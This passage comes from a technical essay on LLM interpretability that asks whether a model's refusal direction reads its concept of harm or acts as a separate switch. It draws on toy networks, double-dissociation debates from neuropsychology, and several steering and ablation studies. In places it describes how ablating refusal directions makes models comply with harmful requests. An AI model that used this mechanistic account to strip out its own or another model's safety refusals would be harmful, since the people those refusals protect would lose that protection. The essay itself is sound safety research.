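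Zhao added that the name "refusal direction" mainly describes what the direction does, and that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting words the model learned to use when refusing. Whether models also represent the idea of declining to answer remained an open question. The reader then asked what would happen if the prompt did not demand "No" or "Certainly". Zhao expected the model to sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes answer with something like "No".

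This exchange concerns what the direction causes, which doesn't establish what activates it. A direction that only produces stock refusal phrases could still be activated by a harm feature, and one that makes the model refuse, whatever words it uses, could still be activated by the word "bomb" rather than by harm.

### A chain from harm to refusal predicts the asymmetry

Even if Zhao and colleagues interpret the reply-inversion results correctly, network A would produce the same results. Setting $H$ to 1 on a harmless request changes A's judgment to "harmful" and makes it refuse. Steering along A's refusal direction also makes it refuse but leaves the judgment at "harmless", because A has no connection from refusal back to $H$. The asymmetry is therefore no reason to doubt that refusal reads harm.

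Zhao and colleagues describe harm and refusal as encoded separately. This is right if it means that the model has two directions with different effects, but refusal may still depend on harm. Another of their results suggests that it does, since adding the harm direction also made models refuse harmless requests. In B and D, raising $H$ alone would change the judgment and leave refusal as it was. This result is the most useful one in the paper for deciding between readout and switch, though Zhao and colleagues treated it as the reason they needed a further test to tell the directions apart.

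This evidence still does not rule out D, where a harm direction found by subtracting averages would include both the shared feature H and the private detector P. Adding that direction would raise judgment through H and refusal through P, so D would produce the same result as A. An experimenter would have to change H without changing P to tell A and D apart.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* draws a similar conclusion from the layers where harm and refusal appear. In its multilingual model, the separation between harmful and harmless prompts peaks at layer 9, while the change that accompanies refusal grows in size from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. The paper interprets the different layers and the near-perpendicular directions as a dissociation between harm and refusal. But refusal would also appear later than harm if it were a readout of harm, because a cause has to come before its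 effect.

### Replications of reply inversion

Reblitz-Richardson repeated the steering in two newer models and at first found a positive result in both. Steering along the harm direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. Neither experiment compared the harm direction with random directions of the same length, so the flips might have come from the size of the disturbance rather than its direction.

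*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares the effects of adding a harm direction and random directions in Llama. The test used 100 items and 20 random directions, with each added vector either half as long as the model's own activation or equally long. The harm direction flipped no replies at either strength and made the model lean further toward "safe", while the random directions weakened its preference. Most items were already near the borderline, and at the 95th percentile the random directions flipped 61% of these at the lower strength and 83% at the higher.

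The Llama replication therefore failed, and counting flips is a poor measure of harm at these strengths. Nobody has run the same control on Qwen2.5-14B, so its 33% flip rate shows that steering changed replies but not that harm was the reason. The original work used Llama 2 and Llama 3, so this failure does not directly refute it, but results from reply inversion need a comparison with random vectors before they can count as evidence about a concept.

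Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, adapted the task to ask about particular kinds of harm. They computed a general harm direction and one direction for each of 11 categories, such as fraud or physical harm. They subtracted from each category's direction its component along the general direction, leaving a perpendicular remainder. They then added these remainders to harmless requests in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

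In all three models, the remainders for hate and violence and for adult content made the model answer "Certainly" most often. The categories ranked similarly across models, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.97. Park and colleagues did not test random directions on this task, but all the vectors added to a given model at a given layer had the same length, and several barely changed its answers. A disturbance of that size was evidently not enough by itself to flip the reply, so these results are better evidence than the flips in Qwen2.5-14B.

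Categories that raised judgments of harm more also tended to cause more refusals, as one would expect if judgments of harm led to refusal. The rank correlations were 0.94 in Gemma, 0.81 in Llama and 0.82 in Qwen. In Qwen, however, the remainder for hate and violence raised judgments of harm by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals on only 1.0% of prompts. The remainder for illegal activity raised judgments of harm by only 5.1 points, yet refusals rose to 7.1%.

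Networks B and D would behave as Qwen does on hate and violence, where judgment changes a lot and refusal hardly changes. A readout with a high threshold could also behave this way if the added harm was enough to produce a "Certainly" but too little to produce a refusal. The threshold alone would not explain why the illegal-activity vector caused more refusals despite having a much smaller effect on judgment. However, that comparison rests on about one refusal against seven, and Park and colleagues counted refusals by searching for fixed phrases, which can miss refusals that are worded differently.

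### Removing the concept

The reverse test is to remove the concept of harm and check whether refusal also disappears. Yeo and colleagues came close to this when they suppressed harm features in Gemma and Llama. This weakened the refusal features and lowered the probability that a reply would begin with "I", the usual start of a refusal, by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama. Suppressing random features lowered it by 0.06 and 0.04. A predicts this result, although the earlier caveat about a private detector also applies.

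Reblitz-Richardson's OLMo-3 experiments appear to include the reverse test, which removes the concept and measures the behavior. Removing a direction for moral judgment at one layer raised refusals from 62 to 74 out of 100 harmful requests. The model newly refused 12 requests and newly answered none, and the 95% interval for the increase runs from 6 to 19 points. If refusal read the model's moral judgment, removing that judgment should have lowered refusals instead.

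However, the ablation did not remove the judgment, since accuracy on the moral questions was 0.742 before and 0.758 after. The direction came from activations just before the model gave an approving or disapproving answer, so it may be part of the process of giving the answer rather than the concept behind it. In network A, disabling the judgment output would likewise leave H and refusal unaffected. Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether refusals rose in OLMo-3 because moral content normally restrains refusal or because the ablation disturbed something near the refusal mechanism.

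It may also be hard to remove the concept of harm by ablating one direction. When Park and colleagues added a category's remainder at one layer, the activations in later layers usually became more aligned with general harm, and more so than after adding random vectors. The remainder was perpendicular to general harm at the layer where they added it, so the layers in between must have converted it into general harm. After a researcher ablates the general direction, those layers could likewise rebuild a harm signal from the remaining information about fraud or violence.

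If a model still refuses harmful requests after its harm direction is ablated, the result is ambiguous until the researcher also asks the model whether those requests are harmful. Suppose the model originally refuses 95% of a set of harmful requests and judges 95% of them harmful. If ablation lowers these figures to 91% and 90%, most of the concept is still there, so the result doesn't show whether refusal depends on it. If refusals fall only to 91% while judgments of harm fall to 10%, and the model still answers other questions normally, most of the remaining refusals must come from something other than the concept the model uses to judge harm.

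## If each can be damaged without the other, are they separate mechanisms?

Suppose a researcher removes a model's harm feature and finds that the model misjudges harmful requests but still refuses them. Ablating the refusal direction instead makes the model stop refusing, though it still judges the requests correctly. Together, these results form a double dissociation. Neuropsychologists have used double dissociations since the 1950s to argue that the mind has separate parts. Others have challenged this argument, often by deliberately damaging small neural networks.

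### Two patients with opposite losses

The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) explains the problem he wanted to solve. Damage to the temporal lobes impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. If it spares the same ability for touch, sight might only be more vulnerable to damage there. Teuber therefore asked for a second patient, with damage elsewhere, who could no longer tell things apart by touch but still could by sight. He thought this would be conclusive proof, though later writers pointed out that the conclusion does not follow with logical certainty.

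Two patients with memory problems illustrate the argument. According to the dominant model of memory in the 1960s, information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory. A patient known as HM, who had lost parts of both temporal lobes in surgery, could repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. The model could explain this if the surgery had removed something that only long-term memory needs. After a head injury, another patient, KF, could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally, which should have been impossible under the model. His case shifted support to models with a second route into long-term memory.

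Network A is laid out like the old memory model, with the harm feature H in the place of short-term memory and refusal in the place of long-term memory. Ablating A's refusal direction removes refusal but leaves H intact, which matches HM, who lost the ability to form new long-term memories but kept his short-term memory. Damaging H can't reproduce the opposite case, KF, whose long-term memory survived damage to his short-term memory, because in A refusal fails along with H. Networks B and D have a route to refusal that does not pass through H, so a researcher can reproduce both cases in them.

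However, A also shows a double dissociation if the researcher damages the judgment output instead of H. The network then still refuses harmful requests but cannot report that they are harmful.

| Network | Double dissociation after damage to H? | Double dissociation after damage to the judgment output? |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes |
| C | On 475 of 500 harmful prompts | Yes |
| D | Yes | Yes |

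If one kind of damage impairs judgment but not refusal, and another does the reverse, this shows at most that each needs something the other doesn't. They may still share everything else, including the concept of harm. *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (Chater, 2003) compares this to allergies. One person can eat peanuts but not prawns, and another can eat prawns but not peanuts. This doesn't mean that people digest the two foods with separate systems, since the difference lies in a few chemical details of one system.

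Teuber's definition required the two patients to have damage in different places. Cognitive neuropsychologists later dropped this condition because they were more interested in how the mind is organized than in the brain. In a language model, the researcher chooses where to cause damage, which is a great advantage only if they know what they have removed. OLMo-3's moral-judgment direction may be part of the process of answering, so even if ablating it had destroyed judgment and spared refusal, the result could have belonged in the right-hand column of the table, where A looks like D.

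### How one system can produce opposite losses

A difference in difficulty between two tasks can look like a double dissociation. Suppose both tasks depend on the same system, but performance on the first holds up under mild damage and then collapses, while performance on the second declines steadily. A patient with mild damage might score 95% on the first task and 70% on the second, and a patient with severe damage might score 5% and 20%. Each patient is better at a different task, but the second patient is worse than the first at both, so different amounts of damage to one system explain the scores. Shallice therefore compares the patients on each task and requires one to do better on the first and the other to do better on the second.

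Some real patients show this pattern. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, cites one patient who read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, and another who read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. No single scale of damage can explain both results, because the first patient did better on abstract words and the second did better on concrete words. One could infer that people have separate systems for reading the two kinds of word.

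Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, produced the same pattern in a network with no separate systems for concrete and abstract words. The network pronounced 40 words by way of their meanings. A direct pathway from the letters gave a first approximation of the meaning, and a loop of "clean-up" connections refined it. Every word used both pathways, but abstract words relied more on the direct one because they had fewer features of meaning for the loop to use. Removing 20% of the direct connections impaired mainly abstract words, and removing 70% of the clean-up connections impaired mainly concrete ones.

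Bullinaria replied that the dispute was about terminology. In his view, the two pathways contribute to different degrees to the two kinds of word, and the only disagreement is whether to call them modules, a word he would rather avoid. He is right that the network has two distinct parts. But both parts contribute to both kinds of word, so a neuropsychologist would be wrong to infer one system for abstract words and another for concrete words. Harm judgment and refusal could be related in the same way if both used an early harm feature and a later one, with judgment relying more on the early one and refusal more on the later one.

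Plaut also found that lesions of the same size had different effects, and saw this as a reason to be cautious about single-patient studies. The same concern applies to a study that ablates one direction in one model.

### One number pushed in two directions

Ganis and Chater (1991), in *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?*, went further and removed even the two pathways. They built a network by hand that computes a series of numbers,

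$$x_{n+1} = \lambda\, x_n\,(1 - x_{n-1}),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the feedback. Plotting each number against the one before it draws a spiral if $\lambda$ is below 2 and a loop if it is above 2. The reason is that a small disturbance around the resting value changes in size by a factor of about $\sqrt{\lambda - 1}$ at each step, so it dies away below 2 and grows above it. In the final version of the network, a group of units does the work of each single unit, so that no unit matters much.

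Suppose the network uses $\lambda = 1.95$ to draw spirals and 2.05 to draw loops. Damage that removes mostly excitatory connections might multiply $\lambda$ by 0.95. This lowers the setting for loops to about 1.95, so the network can draw only spirals. Damage that removes mostly inhibitory connections might multiply $\lambda$ by 1.05. This raises the setting for spirals to about 2.05, so the network can draw only loops. Together, the two kinds of damage produce a complete double dissociation, even though the network has no separate mechanisms for spirals and loops.

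Refusal is a close parallel. Ablating the refusal direction stops the model from refusing, and adding it stops the model from answering. Each behavior can therefore be damaged without the other, even though both depend on whether activity along one direction passes a threshold.

The same explanation is less likely for harm judgment and refusal if both interventions are ablations, since each should then reduce a signal. But removing OLMo-3's refusal direction at a single layer made the model refuse harmful requests more often, so a researcher should check whether each signal rose or fell.

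### Do the dissociations survive in larger networks?

A hand-built network shows what is possible, but says little about what training tends to produce. Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained small networks on a rule with exceptions. One network had to copy eight bits, but flip the last three whenever the first four were all the same. Of the 256 possible inputs, 224 followed the rule and 32 were exceptions. The network had 16 hidden units (units between input and output), about twice as many as the task required. Some of the strongest dissociations they found were these:

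| Damage | Errors on the rule | Errors on the exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking all the weights | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| Removing one hidden unit | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Removing a different hidden unit | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Removing a single input connection | 41.5% | 0.0% |

Damage to the whole network spared the rule but not the exceptions. Only the loss of particular units or connections spared the exceptions, and those parts had no identifiable function of their own but just happened to have a large effect on the output.

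According to Bullinaria, the cases where damage hurt the rule more than the exceptions disappeared when he and Chater moved to larger networks in 1995, leaving a single dissociation in which exceptions fail first. He explains this by comparing each hidden unit's contribution to an output unit with that output unit's total input. In a similar task with 30 hidden units, many single contributions were larger than the total because contributions partly canceled each other out. Removing one could therefore reverse the answer. With 100 hidden units, very few contributions were that large. He estimates that a network may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units before such accidental reversals stop.

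The reassuring results came from random or general damage, but refusal experiments on large language models use targeted damage. Shallice set two conditions for a convincing counterexample from a distributed network. No single neuron should have much influence, and nobody should choose the damaged neurons by a complex procedure that depends on the dissociation to be explained. Someone who ablates a refusal direction has searched for a direction whose removal stops refusals, which makes opposite losses much easier to obtain, whatever the size of the network.

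Bullinaria also found an exception to his conclusion. He trained a network with 100 hidden units on 200 regular items and 20 irregular ones, and varied how often the irregular items appeared. When they appeared about 30 times as often as the regular ones, light damage destroyed mostly regular items and heavy damage mostly irregular ones. With the right amounts and kinds of damage, this fully distributed network showed a double dissociation that passes Shallice's test. The result required a careful balance between regularity and frequency, which natural language may have, since irregular words tend to survive only if people use them often.

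### An argument to the best explanation

Davies thinks these networks show that a double dissociation doesn't logically guarantee separate mechanisms, but that neuropsychologists never really relied on such a guarantee. No evidence in science logically guarantees the theory that explains it. A double dissociation supports separate mechanisms if they explain it better than the available alternatives do, and the networks matter because they add serious alternatives.

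How much support it gives depends on how probable the result is under each theory. Davies takes an estimate from Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow, who trained one network to produce plurals and past tenses. They made 13,720 damaged copies, each without a random 1% of its connections. By a strict definition, 126 copies lost irregular verbs and kept regular ones, and one copy did the reverse. The chance that two randomly chosen copies form a double dissociation is then

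$$2 \times \frac{126}{13{,}720} \times \frac{1}{13{,}720} \approx 1.3 \text{ in a million}.$$

If a network with separate routes for the two kinds of verb produced such pairs more often, finding one would favor separate routes, but only if the pair was chosen at random. A researcher who examined all 13,720 copies would be certain to find one. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (Juola and Plunkett, 2000) describes the double dissociations in a similar network as the expected tails of a bell curve.

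The same reasoning applies to networks A and D. Let $E$ now stand for the finding that an ablation aimed at the harm feature destroys judgment but spares refusal. As in the calculation for the single dissociation, observing $E$ multiplies the odds of D against A by $P(E\mid \text{D})/P(E\mid \text{A})$, but this time the ratio need not be 1.

Suppose a researcher initially thinks A is four times as likely as D, and that $E$ has a probability of 0.6 if D is correct. If they have good evidence that the ablation removed H itself, $E$ would have a probability of perhaps 0.05 under A. Observing $E$ then favors D by a factor of 12, which makes D three times as likely as A. If the ablation might have removed part of the judgment output instead, $E$ could have a probability of 0.4 under A. The factor is then only 1.5, and A remains more likely than D, by 8 to 3. The behavior is the same in both cases,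 so the strength of the evidence from a double dissociation depends mostly on how well the researcher knows what the ablation removed.

### Neurons, rotations and linear maps

A researcher can also miss a double dissociation by damaging the wrong kind of part. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, look for separation at three levels. At the strictest level, two tasks must use different neurons. The second level allows a rotation of the activation space, so each task may use its own set of directions if the sets are perpendicular. The third allows any invertible linear map that does not stretch the space too much, so the sets need not be perpendicular.

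At each level, they search for one subspace per task, ablate each in turn and measure the damage to both tasks. Their double dissociation index is

$$\max\big(0,\ \text{smaller intended loss} - \text{larger side effect}\big),$$

where the losses are drops in accuracy. It is 1 when each ablation destroys its own task and leaves the other untouched, and 0 when the side effects are as large as the intended effects. For the example networks, with damage to H and to refusal, the index on harmful prompts is 0 for A, 0.95 for B and 1 for D.

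The ablations were on recurrent networks with 256 units. One set of networks learned 11 tasks, and the main comparison was between two tasks that share no computation: responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. Another set learned to report either the motion or the color of a noisy display. The networks also differed in the function each unit applies to its input, which was either softplus, which gives only positive outputs, or tanh, which levels off at both ends.

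| Tasks and type of network | Neurons | Rotations | Linear maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite response and stronger stimulus, softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Opposite response and stronger stimulus, tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Motion and color, tanh | about 0 | about 0 | 0.28 |

Whether two tasks have separate mechanisms depends on what the researcher counts as a part of the network. A researcher who ablated only neurons would conclude that the tanh networks have no separate mechanisms for the first pair of tasks, but one who also allowed rotations would find a moderate double dissociation. For motion and color, even allowing rotations is not enough to find one.

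Saha and colleagues tested whether a flexible enough map could separate anything, using random maps that stretched the space just as much and maps trained on shuffled answers. For motion and color, both kinds of map gave an index of 0.01 or less. The method also could not separate tasks that build on each other. When one task was comparing two stimuli and the other was the same comparison with a delay, the best linear map reached 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.00 in tanh networks. The delayed comparison requires everything the first task does and more, as refusal requires H in network A.

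In principle, a linear map can separate two abilities that share a cause. Suppose one neuron responds to harm with activity $h$, and another responds to wording with activity $w$. The network's judgment depends on $h$, and its refusal depends on $h + w$. If $h = 3$ and $w = 2$, the refusal score is 5. Ablating the first neuron sets $h$ to 0, which removes judgment and also lowers the refusal score to 2. But a linear map can use $h$ and $h + w$ as its coordinates. Setting $h$ to 0 while holding $h + w$ at 5 gives $w = 5$, which removes judgment without changing refusal. Setting $h + w$ to 0 while holding $h$ at 3 gives $w = -3$, which removes refusal without changing judgment.

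The index would be perfect even though refusal depends mostly on harm, because the map raises $w$ to make up for the harm it removes. Ordinary ablation of the neuron would not do this. To test whether refusal reads H, a researcher should therefore change H and leave the other causes of refusal unchanged.

Saha and colleagues also report separate subspaces in larger models, for content and style in vision models and for syntax and meaning in language models such as GPT-2 XL, but they tested these by retrieval. For a given sentence, they found its nearest neighbors in each subspace and checked whether the neighbors shared its grammar or its meaning. In GPT-2 XL, neurons alone gave almost no separation, while rotations and linear maps gave a great deal. The paper's abstract describes these subspaces as dissociating under ablation, but the researchers ablated activity during a task only in the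 recurrent networks. Retrieval, like a probe, can show that a model's activations hold two kinds of information in different subspaces, but not that the model would lose one ability and keep the other if one subspace were ablated. They call such behavioral tests a natural next step for vision models.

In the motion and color networks, a single direction fitted by regression predicted motion strength well, accounting for 77% of the variation, and another did the same for color. Ablating either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Ablation had its full effect only when it removed about 15 dimensions per task. Similarly, if a model keeps refusing after one harm direction is ablated, the most likely explanation may be that other dimensions hold most of its information about harm.

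### When a backup takes over

Redundancy can make a behavior look independent of a concept it normally uses. In network C, either H or alarming wording is enough to cause a refusal. The table shows the results for the 500 harmful prompts, all of which C initially refuses.

| What the researcher removes | Refusals lost |
|---|---|
| H | 25 |
| The response to wording | 0 |
| Both | 500 |

Removing either cause alone has little effect, so each seems nearly irrelevant when tested separately. B and C have the same double dissociation index between judgment and refusal, 0.95, although raising H on a harmless prompt makes C refuse and has no effect on B.

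In C, both causes are active on most harmful prompts. A backup can be harder to detect if it becomes active only after the damage. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found evidence of such backups in two chat models, where some refusal-related features stay inactive until others are suppressed. A list of the features active on the original prompt would not include these backups.

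Backups alone can produce a double dissociation. Chater imagines people who normally stand and use their right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. Someone who injures their right hand can still pick fruit with the left but cannot write. Someone who injures their legs can still write from a chair but cannot reach the fruit. Both tasks normally use the same hand and legs, and the opposite losses occur only because each task has a backup for a different part.

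Two tasks may also both depend on dimensions that neither ablation removes. In the motion and color networks, Saha and colleagues ablated the dimensions that belonged to neither task's subspace, and accuracy fell from 87% to 72% on both tasks. The networks therefore showed a clear double dissociation even though both tasks also relied on these remaining dimensions.

This is another reason to run the harm swap in both directions. A backup can keep a model refusing after H is removed, but it cannot explain why adding H alone makes a model refuse.

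## When is a behavior direction a module of its own?

Neuropsychologists used double dissociations to argue that the mind has modules, parts that do their own work largely without the rest. "Module" has at least three precise meanings, and refusal could be a module in all of them and still read the network's concept of harm. To see why, write the activity along the refusal direction as

$$R = s(z),$$

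where $z$ is the information that refusal receives and $s$ is the process that turns it into a decision. Modularity is a property of $s$. Whether the direction is a readout or a free-standing switch depends on $z$. In network A, $z$ is the shared harm feature H. In B it is the wording W, and in C it is both. In D it is the set of lower-level features $u$, from which refusal's private detector makes its own estimate of harm.

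### Encapsulation: what can the process use?

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor listed nine features of modules, including speed, automatic operation and a narrow subject matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) describes one of them, informational encapsulation, as more or less essential. An encapsulated process can use its inputs and its own stored information, but no information held elsewhere. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make the lines look unequal. They still look unequal after the viewer has measured them, because the visual system cannot use what the viewer now knows.

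An encapsulated process still needs inputs. Fodor's example is a parser, which takes in the sounds of speech and uses a stored grammar to identify what kind of sentence the speaker produced. Fodor counted the parser as a module even though everything it does depends on hearing.

By this standard, refusal is encapsulated in all four networks. In A, the refusal process receives only H. If A represents a user's good reason for asking but that reason does not lower H, A still refuses.

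However, the answer depends on where refusal begins. If the prompt is refusal's input, then H is information held elsewhere, so D's refusal is encapsulated but A's is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the opposite mistake, which is to count everything a process consults as its input, making every process encapsulated. A researcher therefore has to decide what counts as refusal's input before asking whether refusal is encapsulated.

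This matters when the networks revise a concept. If they learn that a solvent is poisonous, D keeps helping with requests to slip it into a drink, much as the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who knows they are equal. A starts refusing because the input to its refusal process has changed, even though that process is as closed to other information as before.

Encapsulation comes in degrees in real models. The swaps described earlier showed that most of the moral content OLMo-3 uses for judgment does not reach refusal, whereas in Llama-3.1 moral content reaches refusal about as well as it reaches judgment. Refusal is therefore more encapsulated in OLMo-3, although a single harm direction still supplies about a third of its refusal signal.

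### Near-decomposability: how dense are the links?

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) proposed dividing a complex system into parts by how intensely its elements interact. In a society, for instance, a chart of who talks to whom would show clusters such as families and villages. In a later commentary, quoted in Athenarium's *Stacking dolls, hierarchies, and complex systems*, Augier and Simon call a system nearly decomposable if interaction is much denser within its parts than between them.

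One part of a network can depend heavily on another even when few connections link them. Suppose that A's refusal process has 100 connections among its own units and one incoming connection, from H. By count it is a clear module, since over 99% of its connections are internal, but cutting the connection from H ends refusal altogether.

If we count links, D (the free-standing switch) could even score as less modular than A (the readout). D's own detector has to compute harm from lower-level features, which might take 50 incoming connections, while A needs only one. Weighting each link by its effect would change the result, because refusal in A depends entirely on that one link.

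In OLMo-3, the links into the refusal direction are spread across many components. Reblitz-Richardson traced which attention heads write to it. The strongest head accounts for 11.7% of the heads' refusal-specific effect, the top ten account for 45%, and it takes 67 heads to reach 80%. MLPs also contribute 38% of what the network writes at the decision token. None of the ten strongest heads simply copies harm or moral content, so if refusal reads harm in this model, it does so through many components that each carry a mixture of content.

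### Separate modifiability: can each part change alone?

The definition of modularity given with the four networks is closest to that of the psychologist Saul Sternberg. In *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures* (2001), he calls two parts of a process modular if an experimenter can find one factor that changes the first part but not the second, and another that changes the second but not the first.

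This takes a measure of each part. Refusal rates are what Sternberg calls a composite measure, because they reflect both how well the network detects harm and how much harm it takes to trigger a refusal. One of his examples of separating two such parts is signal detection theory. Suppose that the signal behind refusal varies along a bell curve, with the same spread for harmful and harmless prompts. Let $p_1$ be the refusal rate on harmful prompts, $p_0$ the rate on harmless ones, and $\Phi^{-1}$ the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of the curve. Then

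$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_0), \qquad c = -\tfrac12\big[\Phi^{-1}(p_1) + \Phi^{-1}(p_0)\big].$$

The sensitivity $d'$ measures how well the signal separates the two kinds of prompt, and $c$ measures how high the threshold for refusing is. Here are some invented refusal rates, with $d'$ and $c$ rounded:

| Model | Refuses harmful | Refuses harmless | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
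| After training to be more cautious | 98% | 50% | 2 | −1 |
| After learning more about what is harmful | 93% | 7% | 3 | 0 |

Training for caution changes the threshold without changing the sensitivity, and new knowledge does the reverse. Both affect the refusal rate, so someone who looked only at refusals might conclude that the threshold and sensitivity can't be changed separately.

Network A can behave like this. Its developers could raise its refusal threshold from a harm value of 0.5 to 0.8 without changing H or the judgment output. If the network later learned that the solvent is poisonous and H rose to 0.9 on the relevant requests, it would refuse them. A's threshold is a module in Sternberg's sense, but A is still a readout. Developers could adjust D's threshold just as easily, but D would keep answering those requests unless its private detector also learned about the solvent.

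### What nonlinear processes hide

Sternberg argued that if there are two modules, certain patterns should appear in the data. Henson (2011), in *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, replied that experimenters usually want to infer modules from data, and that many of these patterns are not evidence of two modules if processes can be nonlinear.

For example, additive effects can come from two modules or from one. Two factors have additive effects on a measure when the effect of each is the same whatever the level of the other. This happens if each factor acts on its own module and the measure sums the results, but also if a single unit adds 0.8 times harm to 0.6 times alarming vocabulary. Interactions don't distinguish the two cases either. A single unit that switches on whenever H + W is at least 1 reproduces Network C's interaction of −1 between harm (H) and wording (W). Henson shows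 that even a crossover, where one factor's effect changes sign depending on the level of the other, could come from a single nonlinear process.

More than one measure is needed. Suppose an experimenter records both judgments of harm and refusals for three kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | Judged harmful | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5% | 2% |
| Harmless, alarming wording | 20% | 60% |
| Harmful, plain wording | 80% | 40% |

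Judgments of harm and refusals both rise from the first row to the second, but from the second to the third, judgments of harm rise while refusals fall. No single internal quantity could produce this pattern, called a reversed association, if each measure only rises or only falls as that quantity increases. Something besides the harm value behind the judgments must therefore affect refusal.

Zhao and colleagues' result at the end of the request has this form. Refused harmful requests had a stronger harm signal than answered harmless ones, as expected, but refused harmless requests tended to have a weaker harm signal than answered harmful ones. An imprecise estimate of the harm signal could also produce some of this reversal. The method would not detect D, where H and P agree on every prompt, so judgment and refusal always change together.

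A reversed association also gives little information about where the second process is. Henson points out that when modules feed into other modules, the difference may arise at any earlier stage. Wording might act on refusal directly or on a component that feeds into it.

### Why perpendicular directions can affect each other

Inside a network, researchers can intervene on the parts directly. Wollschläger and colleagues did this for pairs of refusal directions, and a small example shows why perpendicular ones can still affect each other. Let $v$ and $r$ be perpendicular unit vectors, and let an activation have activity 3 along $v$ and 1 along $r$. Ablating $v$ leaves the activity along $r$ at 1, because

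$$r \cdot \big(x - (v\cdot x)\,v\big) = r\cdot x - (v\cdot x)(r \cdot v) = r \cdot x.$$

This holds only at the layer where the ablation is done. If the next layer measures activity along $v$ and adds the same amount along $r$, the activity along $r$ becomes 4 in the intact network and stays at 1 in the ablated one.

Their stricter condition, representational independence, therefore tracks the directions through the network. Write $x_l^{-\mu}$ for the activations at layer $l$ when the researcher ablates direction $\mu$ at every layer. Directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at each of them,

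$$\cos(x_l, \lambda) = \cos(x_l^{-\mu}, \lambda) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(x_l, \mu) = \cos(x_l^{-\lambda}, \mu).$$

Almost no pair of directions could satisfy this literally. A cosine depends on the activation's length as well as its activity along the direction, so ablating one direction can change the cosine with another by shortening the activation, even if the activity along the other stays the same. If $x$ = (3, 4), its cosine with the first axis is 0.6, and removing the second coordinate raises it to 1 although the first coordinate is still 3. This matters little in a stream with thousands of dimensions. Ablating a direction that makes up a tenth of an activation's length shortens the activation by only 0.5%. Comparing the activity along the direction instead of the cosine would avoid the problem.

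Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient descent to search for independent directions. They adjusted a vector until adding it caused refusals and ablating it removed them while leaving answers to harmless prompts nearly unchanged. They also penalized any change in the cosines described above across the first 90% of layers. They then repeated the search, requiring each new direction to be independent of the usual mean-difference direction and of every direction already found.

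The search found several directions whose ablation made models comply with harmful requests much more often than ablating random vectors did, though each new direction tended to work less well than the last. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating more of them together increased compliance, and ablating four or more had a larger effect than ablating the usual direction. Ablating mean-difference directions from several layers together brought no such gain. This is good evidence that the new directions affect partly different things, but it is weaker because Wollschläger and colleagues optimized all of them toward the same target replies, a limitation they acknowledge.

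They conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. The directions could still have a common cause. Suppose a network copies H onto two refusal directions, $r_1$ and $r_2$. Ablating either direction leaves H and the other direction unchanged, so the two are independent by this definition even though the same feature sets both. Ablating both would also work better than ablating only one, as in Gemma.

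### Splitting the definition in two

Representational independence can be used to test whether a refusal direction $\hat r$ is a readout of harm if the other direction, $f$, represents harm. If $\hat r$ is a readout, ablating $f$ should change the activity along $\hat r$ in later layers, but ablating $\hat r$ should not change the activity along $f$. The two equations for independence therefore have to be checked separately, because a readout should violate one and satisfy the other.

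| Does ablating harm change refusal activity? | Does ablating refusal change harm activity? | Simplest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Refusal reads harm |
| No | No | Refusal does not read this harm direction |
| No | Yes | The harm signal depends on refusal |
| Yes | Yes | Each affects the other, or the two estimated directions overlap |

On harmful prompts, A gives the first result, while B and D give the second. C also gives the second on most of these prompts, so the researcher should add H to harmless prompts too, as in the earlier swaps.

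Under the original definition, a pair is independent only in the second row. The other three rows all get the same label, so a readout would be labeled the same as a refusal signal that feeds back into the harm signal.

Wollschläger and colleagues compared refusal directions only with one another, so their results do not show where harm and refusal belong in this table. Two other experiments each roughly match one column. Yeo and colleagues suppressed harm features in a Gemma and a Llama model, and the activity of the refusal features fell by about half. Reblitz-Richardson instead ablated refusal in OLMo-3. A probe could still identify moral content perfectly, and moral judgment hardly changed. In Llama-3.1, the same ablation damaged judgment. Llama-3.1 may therefore belong in the last row, but the two studies used different directions and neither measured harm activity after ablating refusal.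 It would be easy enough to run both ablations on one pair of directions in one model.

### Eleven kinds of refusal, one control

Models refuse for many reasons besides harm. Joad and colleagues extracted a direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, incomplete requests, tasks the model cannot do, and questions that treat it as a person. The directions differ considerably. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for hate speech and help with crime have a cosine of 0.92, but those for general unsafe requests and incomplete requests have a cosine of only 0.13.

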